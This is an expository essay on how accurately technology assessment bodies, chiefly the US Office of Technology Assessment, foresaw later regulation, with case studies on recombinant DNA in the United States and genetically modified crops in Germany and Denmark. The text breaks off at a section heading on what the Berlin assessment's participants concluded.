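# How Well Technology Assessment Has Predicted Later Regulation

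## What technology assessment offices do, and how to score them

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects and the policy options they raise, done for decision makers before or while the technology spreads. Legislatures and ministries have paid for this work since the 1970s, hoping that early information would help lawmakers write better laws. Whether assessors predicted the eventual law is a narrower question, and it is hard to answer because many of them did not see themselves as forecasting law.

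In a 1976 chapter on medicine, *How Can the Impacts of New Medical Technologies Be Assessed?*, analysts at the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the best-known body of this kind, gave an early definition of technology assessment. They described it as broad policy research into the social consequences of a technology, especially those that are unintended, indirect or delayed. They also complained that people used the term loosely, for market research, political campaigns to restrain a technology, and even a shopper's decision to buy a device.

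Technology assessment overlaps with foresight exercises, horizon scanning and the work of advisory boards. A foresight exercise uses scenarios, expert surveys or workshops to describe possible futures in a structured way, and its participants need not analyse any policy. Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of developments that may later need attention. An advisory board is a group of experts or stakeholders whom a government or agency appoints to advise it on a technology. The boundaries are loose in practice. The OECD's *Nine Technology Assessment Case Studies* (2023) included an advisory committee at the US National Institutes of Health alongside parliamentary offices, and listed horizon scanning as one of several methods an assessor might use. For checking predictions, the important difference is how specific the claims are. Horizon scanning identifies only a topic. Assessors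 usually add a range of responses, and a board that recommends a licensing law also specifies a legal form.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Kunkle (1995) showed in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that OTA grew out of two worries. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, wanted a body that would watch new technologies and warn Congress of their side effects, above all on the environment. Many of his colleagues cared more about getting technical advice independent of the president's agencies. Critics called the plan "technology arrestment", and the economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that human societies are too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, even past ones. Daddario replied that the office would supply information and regulate nothing. The House passed the bill 256 to 118 in 1972, after an amendment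 gave members of Congress the board seats meant for presidential appointees. President Nixon signed it that October.

The Technology Assessment Act required OTA to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the Act allowed an assessment to begin only at the request of a committee chair, the governing board (six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties), or the director in consultation with the board.

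Those rules shaped the agency. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, proposed the first study, on generic drugs, to settle an argument in his own subcommittee, and the board approved it without waiting for the outside advisory council to meet. OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, tried to restore the early-warning role with a list of priority topics. The committee chairs on the board saw the list as a threat to their own requests, and he left after about a year. His successor, John Gibbons, ran OTA for 14 years mainly as a service to committees. Kunkle concluded that Congress got an information agency instead of the early-warning body Daddario had planned. Committees that ask for a study are often already thinking about legislation, so a match between an OTA study's subject and a later law is weaker evidence of foresight than it would be for an office that chose its own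 subjects.

OTA's appropriation rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, and over two decades its staff produced roughly 750 full assessments, background papers, case studies and other publications. In 1995 the new Republican majority ended its funding, though Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created it. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics mainly argued that OTA duplicated the work of other bodies; others had long complained of slow reports and bias. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, gave a more political explanation in the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. He said that its supporters were the leaders of the standing committees and that ordinary members hardly knew it. Because OTA took perhaps 1% of the legislative branch's budget, he said, abolishing it let the majority boast of closing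 an agency while giving up little.

### Europe, and Congress today

European parliaments took up the idea while OTA was still working. The German Bundestag decided in 1989 to set up an office, and a network of European parliamentary offices followed in 1990. The Netherlands has the Rathenau Institute, Britain the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, and the European Parliament a unit for Science and Technology Options Assessment. In a joint study published by the Europäische Akademie (2004), a German institute, practitioners from across the continent distinguished "classical" assessment, in which experts inform politicians, from participatory assessment, which also involves stakeholders and lay citizens. The participatory kind was strongest in Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The practitioners admitted that early assessors had hoped to find laws of technical progress that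 a state could use to steer it, and had not found them. European offices also tend to give policy makers concrete recommendations, so their work is easier to check against later law than OTA's.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, now does most of the legislature's technology assessment. It produced 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a dedicated science and technology office with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. Blair doubts that GAO has matched OTA's peer review or its access to outside experts. Some members of Congress want a separate body again. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reported on 2 November 2026 that they had introduced another bill to revive OTA, with artificial intelligence as a prominent reason. The Federation of American Scientists, an advocacy group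 that keeps OTA's archive, endorsed the bill in *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How OTA made a report, and why it offered options

A typical assessment began with a letter from a committee. Once the board had approved the request, a project director assembled a team of two to six people, often mixing natural and social scientists, and recruited an advisory panel from groups with a stake in the subject. The team held workshops, read the literature, commissioned papers from contractors and sent drafts through several rounds of outside review. In the early years contractors did most of the work, but congressional staff found the results too technical, so OTA's own staff took over the writing. They also summarized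 each report on a single page, which the office called a "Senator-sized summary".

The 1976 chapter broke a comprehensive assessment into ten elements, none of which is a forecast of what government will do. The analyst states the problem, defines the technology and its alternatives, identifies and then evaluates the impacts, and works out who has the power to decide. The analyst then sets out the options for those decision makers, the likely winners and losers, and broader ways of solving the same problem, such as preventing a disease instead of developing a new treatment for it. The analyst finishes with the outside events that could upset the analysis and with conclusions, "possibly" including recommendations.

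OTA offered options rather than recommendations partly for political reasons. During the 1972 debate, members had worried that OTA would make policy in their place, and the bill's sponsors had promised that it would not. Charles Mosher, the board's first vice-chairman, warned the advisory council that Congress "would immediately rebel" at any sign of it. Options also suited the subject. A statement that a licensing scheme would cost a certain amount and slow adoption is conditional, so it can be right even if Congress never considers licensing. Blair adds that recommending one course would have required the staff to weigh values outside the assessment. He says OTA made recommendations in its first assessment, saw the mistake and never did so again.

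### The 1993 staff review

The agency's own records complicate that last claim. In 1992 Gibbons asked five staff members to examine the policy analysis in OTA's reports, and they produced an internal document, *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). Two reviewers read each of 18 reports, interviewed the project directors and scored the reports from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The team also consulted current and former congressional staff, former project directors and ten outside experts. Nearly all the outside experts thought OTA was the best technology policy organization, or close to it.

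The reviewers gave the 18 reports an average of 3.8 for describing the problem and its context but only 2.8 for the goals and options. Options filled about 15% of the pages. Eight reports contained little or no analysis of what the options would cost or achieve, and only half compared the options with one another. About half the project directors said the options came from staff brainstorming, and about half said they came from the director "sitting and thinking". Seven reports contained explicit or implicit recommendations, and the reviewers found nothing in the 1972 act that forbade them.

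In a comparison directly relevant to foresight, the reviewers classed 13 reports as problem-driven, meaning the team started with a problem to fix, and five as technology-driven, meaning the team started with a technology and asked what effects it might have.

| Average score (1 to 5) | Problem-driven (13 reports) | Technology-driven (5 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and context | 4.1 | 3.1 |
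| Goals and options | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The reviewers tentatively suggested that analysts may find current problems easier to understand than future ones, but five reports are too few to settle this. Programme managers had picked the reports as examples of good policy analysis, which makes the low marks for options more notable.

The team chose not to count a report's influence on legislation as a sign of quality, so its scores measure how well OTA's analysts argued, not whether later events proved them right. The judgements were also unreliable. The reviewers and a group of former congressional staff both read ten of the same reports for lapses of objectivity. Each group found lapses in five, but they agreed about only four of the ten reports, fewer than the five or so expected by chance. People scoring old assessments against later law should expect some similar disagreement and publish their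 reasons for each case.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty facing all technology assessment in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can cheaply change how it develops, but nobody yet knows which effects will need correcting. By the time the effects are clear, firms have invested in the technology and users have built habits around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

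By 1976, OTA's analysts had met both halves of this dilemma while choosing topics. They wrote that some medical technologies were too speculative for anyone to forecast their impacts or frame a sensible policy, and that others were so far advanced that an assessment would come too late to be of much use. One response is anticipatory governance, which means building the capacity to prepare for several futures without predicting one. Because of the dilemma, a score should depend as much on a warning's date as on its content. Assessors who describe a coming law in detail a year before it passes, when the bill is already in committee, have shown less foresight than those who named only the problem 15 years earlier.

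### Scoring an assessment

A fair scorer judges separately whether an assessment predicted the issue (the problem that government came to regulate), the instrument (the legal form it chose), and the timing. Suppose that in 2000 an assessment panel warns that delivery robots will injure pedestrians and expects a national licensing law within five years. In 2012 the legislature responds to such injuries by letting each city issue permits. The panel was right about the issue but wrong about the instrument and the timing, and a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" would hide most of that. If the assessors gave no date, timing can't be scored, but one can still measure the regulatory lag, which is the time from when a technology becomes feasible to when government makes rules in response to it.

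Errors run in two directions. A false alarm is a regulation, or a harm calling for regulation, that assessors expected and that did not come. An omission is a regulation that came although the assessments had not raised its subject. Two ratios from the study of search engines and medical tests capture them:

- Precision = warnings that regulation followed ÷ all warnings
- Recall = regulations that someone had warned of ÷ all regulations

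Suppose an office issues 20 warnings about a technology, and legislators later pass eight laws on it. Five of the warnings each match a different law. Precision is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%, and recall is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%. The other 15 warnings are false alarms, and the three laws the office did not foresee are omissions.

An office can raise its recall by warning of everything. If it issued 60 warnings that together covered all eight laws, its recall would reach 100%, but its precision would fall to about 13%, and a legislature acting on its advice would waste a great deal of effort. Scores also depend on how strictly a match is defined. If a warning had to name both the issue and the right legal instrument, and only two of the original five did, precision would drop to 10% and recall to 25%. Counting warnings and choosing a waiting period also involve judgement. A scorer can treat one long warning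 as three short ones. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewers knew of several laws that had passed about five years after the report they resembled, and a scorer who stopped counting after three years would have called those reports false alarms.

### Four obstacles

Even careful counting is less reliable when the assessors help to write the law. The reviewers noted that those late laws showed many signs of OTA's earlier work, which suggests that the reports had shaped them. Blair recalls that in the late 1980s, while Congress was debating the Clean Air Act, OTA's staff modelled for both sides of a committee how particular provisions would affect a given state. Any resemblance between their reports and the final statute is evidence of influence at least as much as of foresight. Drafting records can sometimes separate the two, as can a comparison with places where lawmakers adopted the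 same rule without using the report.

A successful warning can also be scored as a mistake. The German sociologist Gotthard Bechmann described the paradox behind this in a 1994 essay, which Grunwald, Krings and colleagues translated in *Back to the Roots* (2025). If people heed a warning, nobody can establish afterwards whether the harm would have happened, and a warning that people ignore until the harm comes has achieved nothing. In a count of laws, assessors score a hit if a government heeds their warning by legislating, but the same warning counts as a false alarm if manufacturers redesign the product and no law follows. Low precision is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement unless someone has checked why the law never came.

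Lists of options are also hard to score, because a long enough list cannot be wrong. Bechmann retells the story of King Croesus, whom the oracle at Delphi told that he would destroy a great empire if he crossed the river Halys. He crossed it and destroyed his own. OTA's reports were less ambiguous, but five of the 18 in the 1993 sample offered more than 20 options each. One of them, on communications, offered over 50, ranging from minimal federal action to much more extensive action. Finding the eventual law in such a list is little evidence that OTA predicted it. A stricter rule gives credit for an instrument only where the authors called it likely or favoured it over the others. Even long lists could leave out the eventual outcome. Only three of the 18 reports included any option for a smaller federal role, so readers would seldom have found deregulation among the options.

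People also tend to remember successful predictions. When asked in the interview for cases in which OTA's foresight had proved valuable, Blair named its study of competition in the electricity industry, which found that deregulation was technically workable if done with care. He said that OTA had also been early on climate change, health care and biotechnology. He may well be right about all four, but he was asked only for successes, and people have little reason to remember a warning about a technology that failed in the market or a harm that never came. Four good examples out of some 750 publications don't measure precision. A scorer has to fix the set of reports and the set of laws before looking for matches, and then count even the reports that nobody mentions any more.

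## Recombinant DNA and commercial biotechnology in the United States

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut the molecule at a particular short sequence. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, which bind to any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. A researcher can therefore splice an animal gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene each time it divides, and with the right control signals it also makes the gene's protein. By 1981 scientists had engineered bacteria to make human insulin, interferon and growth hormone.

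The researchers who developed recombinant DNA technology were also the first to warn about it, before anyone had a product to sell. Lawyers, journalists, federal officials and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) later predicted what laws would follow.

### The warning and the Asilomar conference

Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, during most of the controversy. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), he traced the alarm to an experiment that the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned in 1971. One step would have put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. After consulting other colleagues, Berg postponed that step.

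The technique soon became much easier. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a Gordon Research Conference in New Hampshire that he and his collaborators had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Two researchers in the audience asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. They warned in their letter that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), only a narrow majority wanted to publish the letter.

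The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that linked DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. It also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that October.

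About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from abroad, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with containment rules that grew stricter with the suspected hazard. The organisers drafted the statement overnight, and Fredrickson found that only four or five people voted against it. The RAC held its first meeting the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Asilomar, a favourite precedent for people writing about AI governance, is poor evidence of foresight about law because the participants wrote the rules that the government adopted.

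Some of the lawyers at Asilomar made forecasts about regulation. Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, told the scientists that government would ultimately determine the policy, and Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania expected public bodies to insist on a say. Both were right in general terms, but neither said what legal form regulation would take or when it would come. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules, but the Department of Labor never took on that role. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that one panel's recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation".

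NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They banned the experiments that looked most dangerous and set four levels of physical containment for the rest, from ordinary good laboratory practice (P1) to airlocks and sealed glove boxes (P4). They also required biological containment, the use of weakened organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. NIH could enforce the guidelines only by withdrawing its grants. Other federal agencies chose to comply, but companies were free to ignore the rules. About 30 industry representatives met with NIH that June but hesitated to commit to the guidelines because they wanted to protect trade secrets.

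### The federal statute that never came

The gap in coverage led many people to expect a statute. In March 1977 an interagency committee under Fredrickson concluded that no existing law, or combination of laws, would clearly cover all recombinant DNA research. It recommended new legislation and specified its contents. That spring Time's *Doomsday* referred to "impending federal legislation" that would restrain industrial laboratories as well. That summer *Legislating the Laboratories*, an article by Sullivan, the science editor of the New York Times, described the legislation as moving toward enactment.

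The two leading bills differed over who should be in charge. Senator Edward Kennedy's would have created an 11-member national commission to license and inspect laboratories, with six members who had never worked professionally in biological research. Representative Paul Rogers's House bill left regulation to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, with an advisory committee and local inspectors. One bill allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day, and the other allowed fines of up to $50,000. None of the recombinant DNA bills introduced between 1976 and 1979 passed. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve, and other histories give different totals.

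New evidence about risk removed much of the urgency. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had argued for tighter restrictions in response to the 1974 moratorium. By 1977 he had run experiments on K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and told NIH that it posed no danger to people when researchers used it as a host for recombinant DNA. That June, about 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that laboratory work with DNA inserts could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Another team reported that genes sometimes pass between lower and higher organisms in nature, which made the technique look less novel.

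Scientists used these findings to lobby Congress, sometimes circulating drafts before publication. Sullivan reported that 277 participants at two Gordon conferences that summer signed protests against the bills. James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, now complained of hysteria.

*The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House staff memorandum by Zimmerman from early 1978, puts more weight on legislative procedure. Zimmerman wrote that the relevant subcommittees, the White House, NIH and most scientists had agreed all along that the NIH guidelines should bind everyone. In his account, the bills stalled because they contained so much administrative detail that members proposed too many amendments. The most contested provision would have limited the power of states and cities to set stricter rules. Universities lobbied for strong federal preemption and environmental groups lobbied against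 it. Zimmerman proposed a simpler two-year law that extended the guidelines to industry, with a civil penalty of $5,000. Fredrickson endorsed it, but it also failed. In June 1978, Kennedy and five other senators wrote to Secretary Joseph Califano, saying that legislation would probably not pass and that he should use his existing powers instead.

Zimmerman was defending a bill, so he had reason to treat the scientists' objections as misunderstandings. Still, his account fits the continued support for binding rules after the scare, which the risk evidence alone does not explain. In May 1979 the RAC itself voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favour of making compliance mandatory outside NIH. The safety findings probably contributed to the delay by making it seem less risky. With no accident to respond to, members of Congress had little reason to settle their quarrel over local powers.

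Federal regulation came through guidelines rather than the statute that some people predicted in 1977, though the prospect of a statute did change behaviour. In December 1978 Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, approved revised guidelines that reserved a fifth of the seats on each institution's biosafety committee for outsiders. He also added more non-scientists to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that companies followed the guidelines partly to avoid a statute. Maryland and New York passed their own laws, and several towns, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed ordinances or resolutions.

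The original warning about laboratory hazards looks like a false alarm, although nobody could have known that in 1973. The later experiments give some reason to believe that the common work with K-12 was never very dangerous, so the precautions may not have prevented any harm. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, estimated in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the caution delayed research by two or three years at most.

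### OTA's 1981 report

In 1976, thirty representatives asked OTA to study recombinant DNA. By the time the office published its report in April 1981, the bills had failed and NIH had relaxed its guidelines so far that about 85% of permitted experiments needed only the lowest level of containment. The report came too late for the debate that had prompted it, but early in the commercial industry's development. Its advisory panel included Harold Green, the lawyer from Asilomar, and Norton Zinder, a member of the committee that had called for the moratorium, so OTA drew partly on people who had already shaped the policy.

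The analysts judged that the guidelines and existing federal laws were adequate in most cases. Those laws would clearly cover drugs, foods, chemicals and pesticides, however they were made. The analysts were less sure about the production process and least comfortable with voluntary compliance by industry, which Patricia King, a lawyer on the RAC, called "the worst of all possible worlds". The committee had been reviewing companies' plans for large-scale production since 1979, at first without an expert in industrial fermentation, and it could not punish anyone who ignored its advice.

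Deliberate release was the other weak point. Companies hoped to use engineered microbes to extract metals from ore, recover oil and clean up pollution, all of which meant releasing large numbers of living organisms into the environment. The Toxic Substances Control Act, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any new "chemical substance", seemed the law most likely to apply. The Office of Technology Assessment found that EPA had taken two positions in December 1977 on whether a living organism was a chemical substance. Its administrator told a Senate subcommittee that Congress could not have meant to include all living things, but two weeks later the agency published a notice stating that the definition did not exclude life forms. The office wrote that the Act would have great potential for regulating the industry if EPA adopted the broad reading and it survived in court,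 but did not estimate how likely that was.

The report's *Summary* gave Congress eight options:

| Option for Congress | What happened |
|---|---|
| A. Leave policy to NIH and the regulatory agencies | Closest to the outcome |
| B. Require an interagency report on the agencies' legal powers and plans | Congress did not require one, but the White House led a similar review from 1984 |
| C. Monitor all recombinant DNA work for a limited number of years | Not adopted |
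| D. Make the NIH guidelines binding on everyone | Not adopted |
| E. Require an environmental impact statement and agency approval before any release | No new statute, but courts and agencies imposed reviews under existing laws |
| F. Pass a comprehensive statute, from research to production | Not adopted |
| G. Make NIH rescind the guidelines | Not adopted, though NIH relaxed them further |
| H. Consider regulating work with all hazardous microbes, engineered or not | Congress legislated on dangerous pathogens in 1996 and 2002 |

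OTA's list of options was wide enough to cover almost any outcome, but its analysis leaned slightly towards option A, with some extra attention to releases. OTA wrote that the existing system seemed to be working fairly well, doubted that the limited risks justified the burden of a comprehensive law, and gave several reasons for keeping the guidelines. This judgement was sound but not difficult, since Congress had just spent three years failing to pass a statute. Option H is more impressive because OTA called its subject an emerging issue, though outside the study, 15 years before Congress first ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens. Congress acted mainly out of fear of terrorism, which was not the reason OTA had given.

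### Field tests and the Coordinated Framework

The dispute over releases began in 1983, when NIH approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with bacteria from which researchers had deleted a gene that helps frost form. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued. In May 1984 a federal judge blocked the test and barred NIH from approving any others. An appeals court lifted the wider ban in February 1985 but kept the block on the California test, because NIH had not properly carried out the environmental assessment that the National Environmental Policy Act requires of federal agencies. Researchers sprayed the bacteria outdoors in April 1987, after EPA approved field tests under the pesticide law.

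OTA had identified the right problem, and its option E named environmental review as a remedy, but it was less accurate about the legal route. OTA's analysts worried that courts would rule against an agency for stretching a statute too far. The plaintiffs instead won by showing that NIH had done too little under the National Environmental Policy Act, which already bound it. That Act does not appear in OTA's table of the ten statutes most applicable to commercial genetic engineering, although there had been earlier signs that it could matter. According to the National Library of Medicine, Friends of the Earth had sued in the 1970s to hold up research until NIH completed an environmental impact statement. Zimmerman's failed bill would have exempted changes to the guidelines from the Act.

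The White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology in June 1986. It rested on the premise that existing statutes were sufficient, and it divided responsibility among agencies mainly by a product's intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept foods and drugs, EPA took pesticides and many other engineered microbes, and the Department of Agriculture took plants that might carry pest risks. EPA claimed authority over non-pesticide microbes by treating them as chemical substances, the broad reading that OTA had described five years earlier. Meanwhile, the European Community was moving towards dedicated laws on engineered organisms.

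The framework matches OTA's main finding well, and it also addresses a warning that regulation spread across several agencies would produce conflicting interpretations. Coordination still proved difficult. Fredrickson recorded that by 1990 EPA was refusing to attend meetings of the committee that the government had set up in 1986 to coordinate the agencies. It is hard to say how much OTA influenced the framework, because federal agencies had been studying their own powers since 1980, and agencies that do so often conclude that their existing authority is sufficient.

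### Patents on plants and animals

OTA's clearest forecast was about patents. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that an inventor could patent a bacterium engineered to break down crude oil. The majority held that the important distinction was between products of nature and human inventions, living or not. The ruling left open whether the same reasoning applied to plants and animals.

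The Office of Technology Assessment noted that nothing in the Court's reasoning limited the ruling to microbes, although the office thought nobody could predict how broadly later judges would read it. It argued that more complex organisms "probably could not be patented" anyway, because inventors would fail the enablement requirement. A patent must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and a written description is usually not enough to make a living thing. Inventors of microbes had solved this problem by depositing a sample in a public collection, but the office thought deposits of animals or insects might be impractical. It added that if scientists learned to grow whole organisms from single stored cells, there would be no reason to treat those organisms differently from microbes.

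The forecast failed within a few years. In 1985 the Patent Office's appeals board ruled in *Ex parte Hibberd* that ordinary patents could cover maize plants, seeds and tissue cultures, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that such patents were valid. Plant breeders could meet the enablement requirement by depositing seed. In April 1987 the Patent Office announced that it would consider applications for animals, and a year later it granted Harvard a patent on a mouse carrying a gene that made it prone to cancer. The inventors could describe how to insert the gene into an embryo, which gave a skilled reader a method to follow without a full written description of the mouse.

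OTA's analysts correctly saw that the Court's reasoning applied beyond microbes, and with tissue culture they came close to one of the ways around the difficulty. But they mistook a practical obstacle for a stable legal limit. Applicants had a strong financial reason to find a way past it, and stored seed was an obvious candidate. This is also one of the few places in the report where the analysts said what would "probably" happen in law, so their prediction can be shown to be wrong.

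### "Splicing Life" and human gene therapy

OTA left human uses out of its study but suggested that Congress either create a commission on them or extend the term of an existing presidential commission on medical ethics. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, had already used recombinant DNA in 1980 to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, for thalassemia, an inherited blood disease. He did so without authorisation, and NIH penalised him by restricting his grants.

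The presidential commission published *Splicing Life* in November 1982. According to Walters's foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the commission tried to calm the debate by comparing gene therapy with conventional drugs. It discussed several ways to oversee the new field, including giving the RAC a broader membership and a new task. The commission took the idea of this "third-generation RAC" from Fredrickson, who had proposed it shortly after leaving NIH.

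The RAC then accepted responsibility for reviewing proposed trials one by one and set up a working group, which Walters chaired. Between late 1984 and mid-1985 the group wrote "Points to Consider", a set of questions for researchers. The review procedure was ready about five years before the first authorised trial of human gene transfer began in 1990. In the other parts of this case, regulators were reacting to work that scientists had already done or were about to do.

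The RAC's review later ceased to be the main control on gene therapy trials. FDA built its own expertise in the early 1990s and reviewed the same trials confidentially, under its existing powers over experimental drugs. In 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, tried to abolish the RAC, but scientific societies and others objected. Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, which led to demands for stricter rules for all research on people. NIH ended the RAC's review of individual trials in 2019. *Splicing Life* identified both the issue and an instrument that the government used for decades, but the RAC expanded its role in response to the commission's report, so the match mostly reflects the report's influence rather than foresight.

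### Scoring the case

| Who expected what | Issue | Instrument | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists, 1973–75: laboratory hazards need containment rules | Right | Right, but they helped to write the rules | No date given; full guidelines came in 1976 |
| Officials and press, 1977: a federal statute is coming | Right | Wrong | Wrong; they expected it soon |
| OTA, 1981: existing law mostly suffices, but releases are uncertain | Right | Partly right | No date given; the first injunction came three years later |
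| OTA, 1981: complex organisms will probably fail the patent tests | Right | Wrong | No date given; the Patent Office accepted plants in 1985 and animals in 1987 |
| Presidential commission, 1982: a broader RAC could oversee gene therapy | Right | Right, but the RAC acted on the report | No date given; procedures were ready by 1985 |

The experts predicted the issue well in every row, although only the scientists of 1973 raised a subject that was not yet under public discussion. Both clear successes in predicting the regulatory instrument came from people whose advice the government was already inclined to take. Those who were mainly observing had one partial success and two failures in predicting it. Hardly anyone offered a date, and the people who implied one, in 1977, were wrong.

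OTA also left the Department of Agriculture out of the three agencies it expected to matter most for commercial biotechnology. Those were FDA, EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's workplace regulator. OSHA decided that its existing standards were enough and wrote no special rules, while the Department of Agriculture became the main regulator of field trials of engineered crops. The department relied on laws against plant pests, which were also missing from OTA's table of ten statutes.

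## Genetically modified crops in Europe

European governments wrote new laws for engineered crops, which covered a plant because of how it was made, while American agencies regulated the crops under existing statutes through the Coordinated Framework. Assessors in Germany and Denmark had been studying the subject for nearly a decade before engineered soybeans and maize won European approval in 1996. They focused mainly on whether the plants could harm people or the environment. The political fight that followed was also about who would control the seed supply, whether shoppers could avoid the products, and whether food regulators could still be trusted.

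### Two early exercises, 1987

In 1984 the Bundestag set up an inquiry commission of legislators and outside experts on the opportunities and risks of genetic engineering. They reported in January 1987. They wanted safety rules that would bind companies as well as publicly funded laboratories. They also asked for a five-year halt to releases of microbes carrying foreign genes, but not to releases of plants carrying them.

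The commission was right that Germany would get binding rules. The Bundestag passed a Gene Technology Act in 1990, though a court ruling had hastened it. The chronology in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Biotechnology in a Global Economy* (1991) lists the 1989 ruling, which stopped construction of a German test plant for making human insulin with engineered organisms. The judges held that such a plant needed a law passed by parliament, which gave the chemical industry its own reason to want one. The commission's proposed pause also concerned microbes, not the crops covered by Europe's later halt.

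Denmark legislated first, with the Gene Technology Act of 1986. *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* (Levidow, 2007) traces the Danish debate to environmental groups, above all NOAH, the national affiliate of Friends of the Earth, which published booklets in the mid-1980s calling for a law on releases of genetically modified organisms. The Act prohibited releases unless enough was known about their ecological consequences. Nobody could meet that condition for several years, so the Act was in effect a ban.

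The Danish Board of Technology, which advises parliament, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Richard Sclove describes the method in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2010). The Board recruits about 15 lay people who roughly mirror the population. They read and discuss briefing material, question experts and interest groups at a public forum, and present their own report at a press conference in the parliament building. The first panel considered ethics as well as risk, and parliament accepted its advice to exclude animals from the national gene technology research programme for 1987 to 1990.

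The panel influenced research funding, but it could not have predicted the Danish release law, which already existed. The wider Danish debate is a better example of foresight. Parliament had set aside money for public information on biotechnology, some of it for critics, and NOAH organised ten conferences on topics including food labelling, organic farming, seed patents and the effects on poor countries. Between 1987 and 1990 the Board and an adult education association supported more than 500 local meetings. Years before the crops arrived, Danes were therefore already discussing much of what Europeans later fought over.

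### How the Berlin assessment worked

The most thorough European technology assessment examined crops genetically engineered to survive broad-spectrum herbicides. These herbicides kill nearly every plant, so farmers normally cannot spray them on a field where a crop is growing. With an inserted gene, the crop survives the spray while the weeds die. Critics expected heavier use of chemicals and more dependence on the companies that sold both seed and herbicide, while the companies expected lower doses of less harmful products.

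The sociologist Wolfgang van den Daele, the geneticist Alfred Pühler and the ecologist Herbert Sukopp ran the assessment from the Social Science Research Center Berlin between February 1991 and June 1993. The federal research ministry paid about DM 1.6 million. *Transgenic Herbicide-Resistant Crops* (van den Daele, Pühler and Sukopp, 1997), the organisers' own account, reports that the first conference included 20 people from research institutions, 11 from environmental, consumer and organic farming groups, ten from industry and seven from government agencies. A committee of the three organisers and one person each from the regulators, industry and the critics made the strategic decisions, and each member could in effect veto them. Scientists from the environmental groups and their allied institutes received about 30% of the DM 405,000 in expert fees.

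The experts wrote reports, other participants commented on them, and everyone debated the results at a series of conferences. A working group in Berlin then broke each dispute into a chain of claims and replies. One 32-step chain concerned a claim by the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, that inserting a foreign gene disturbs a plant's other genes in a way that does not happen naturally. Its opponents replied that "jumping genes", stretches of DNA that move around inside ordinary plants, cause the same kind of disturbance. The institute proposed several differences, and its opponents answered each one. The organisers then drafted the conclusion that neither evidence nor theory showed a greater disturbance from inserted genes, and invited participants to accept it or explain why they did not.

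This method made it hard to keep repeating a claim after someone had answered it well. It also gave great power to whoever chose the questions. At the first conference, the environmental groups asked for a "problem-induced" assessment, which would start from weeds and compare all the ways of controlling them, including organic farming. The organisers kept to a "technology-induced" assessment, which started from the new crops and examined their consequences. As a concession, they commissioned one report on weed control in organic farming. They rejected proposals for expert reports on the interests and power of the parties, arguing that experts have no special authority over value judgements.

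### What the participants concluded

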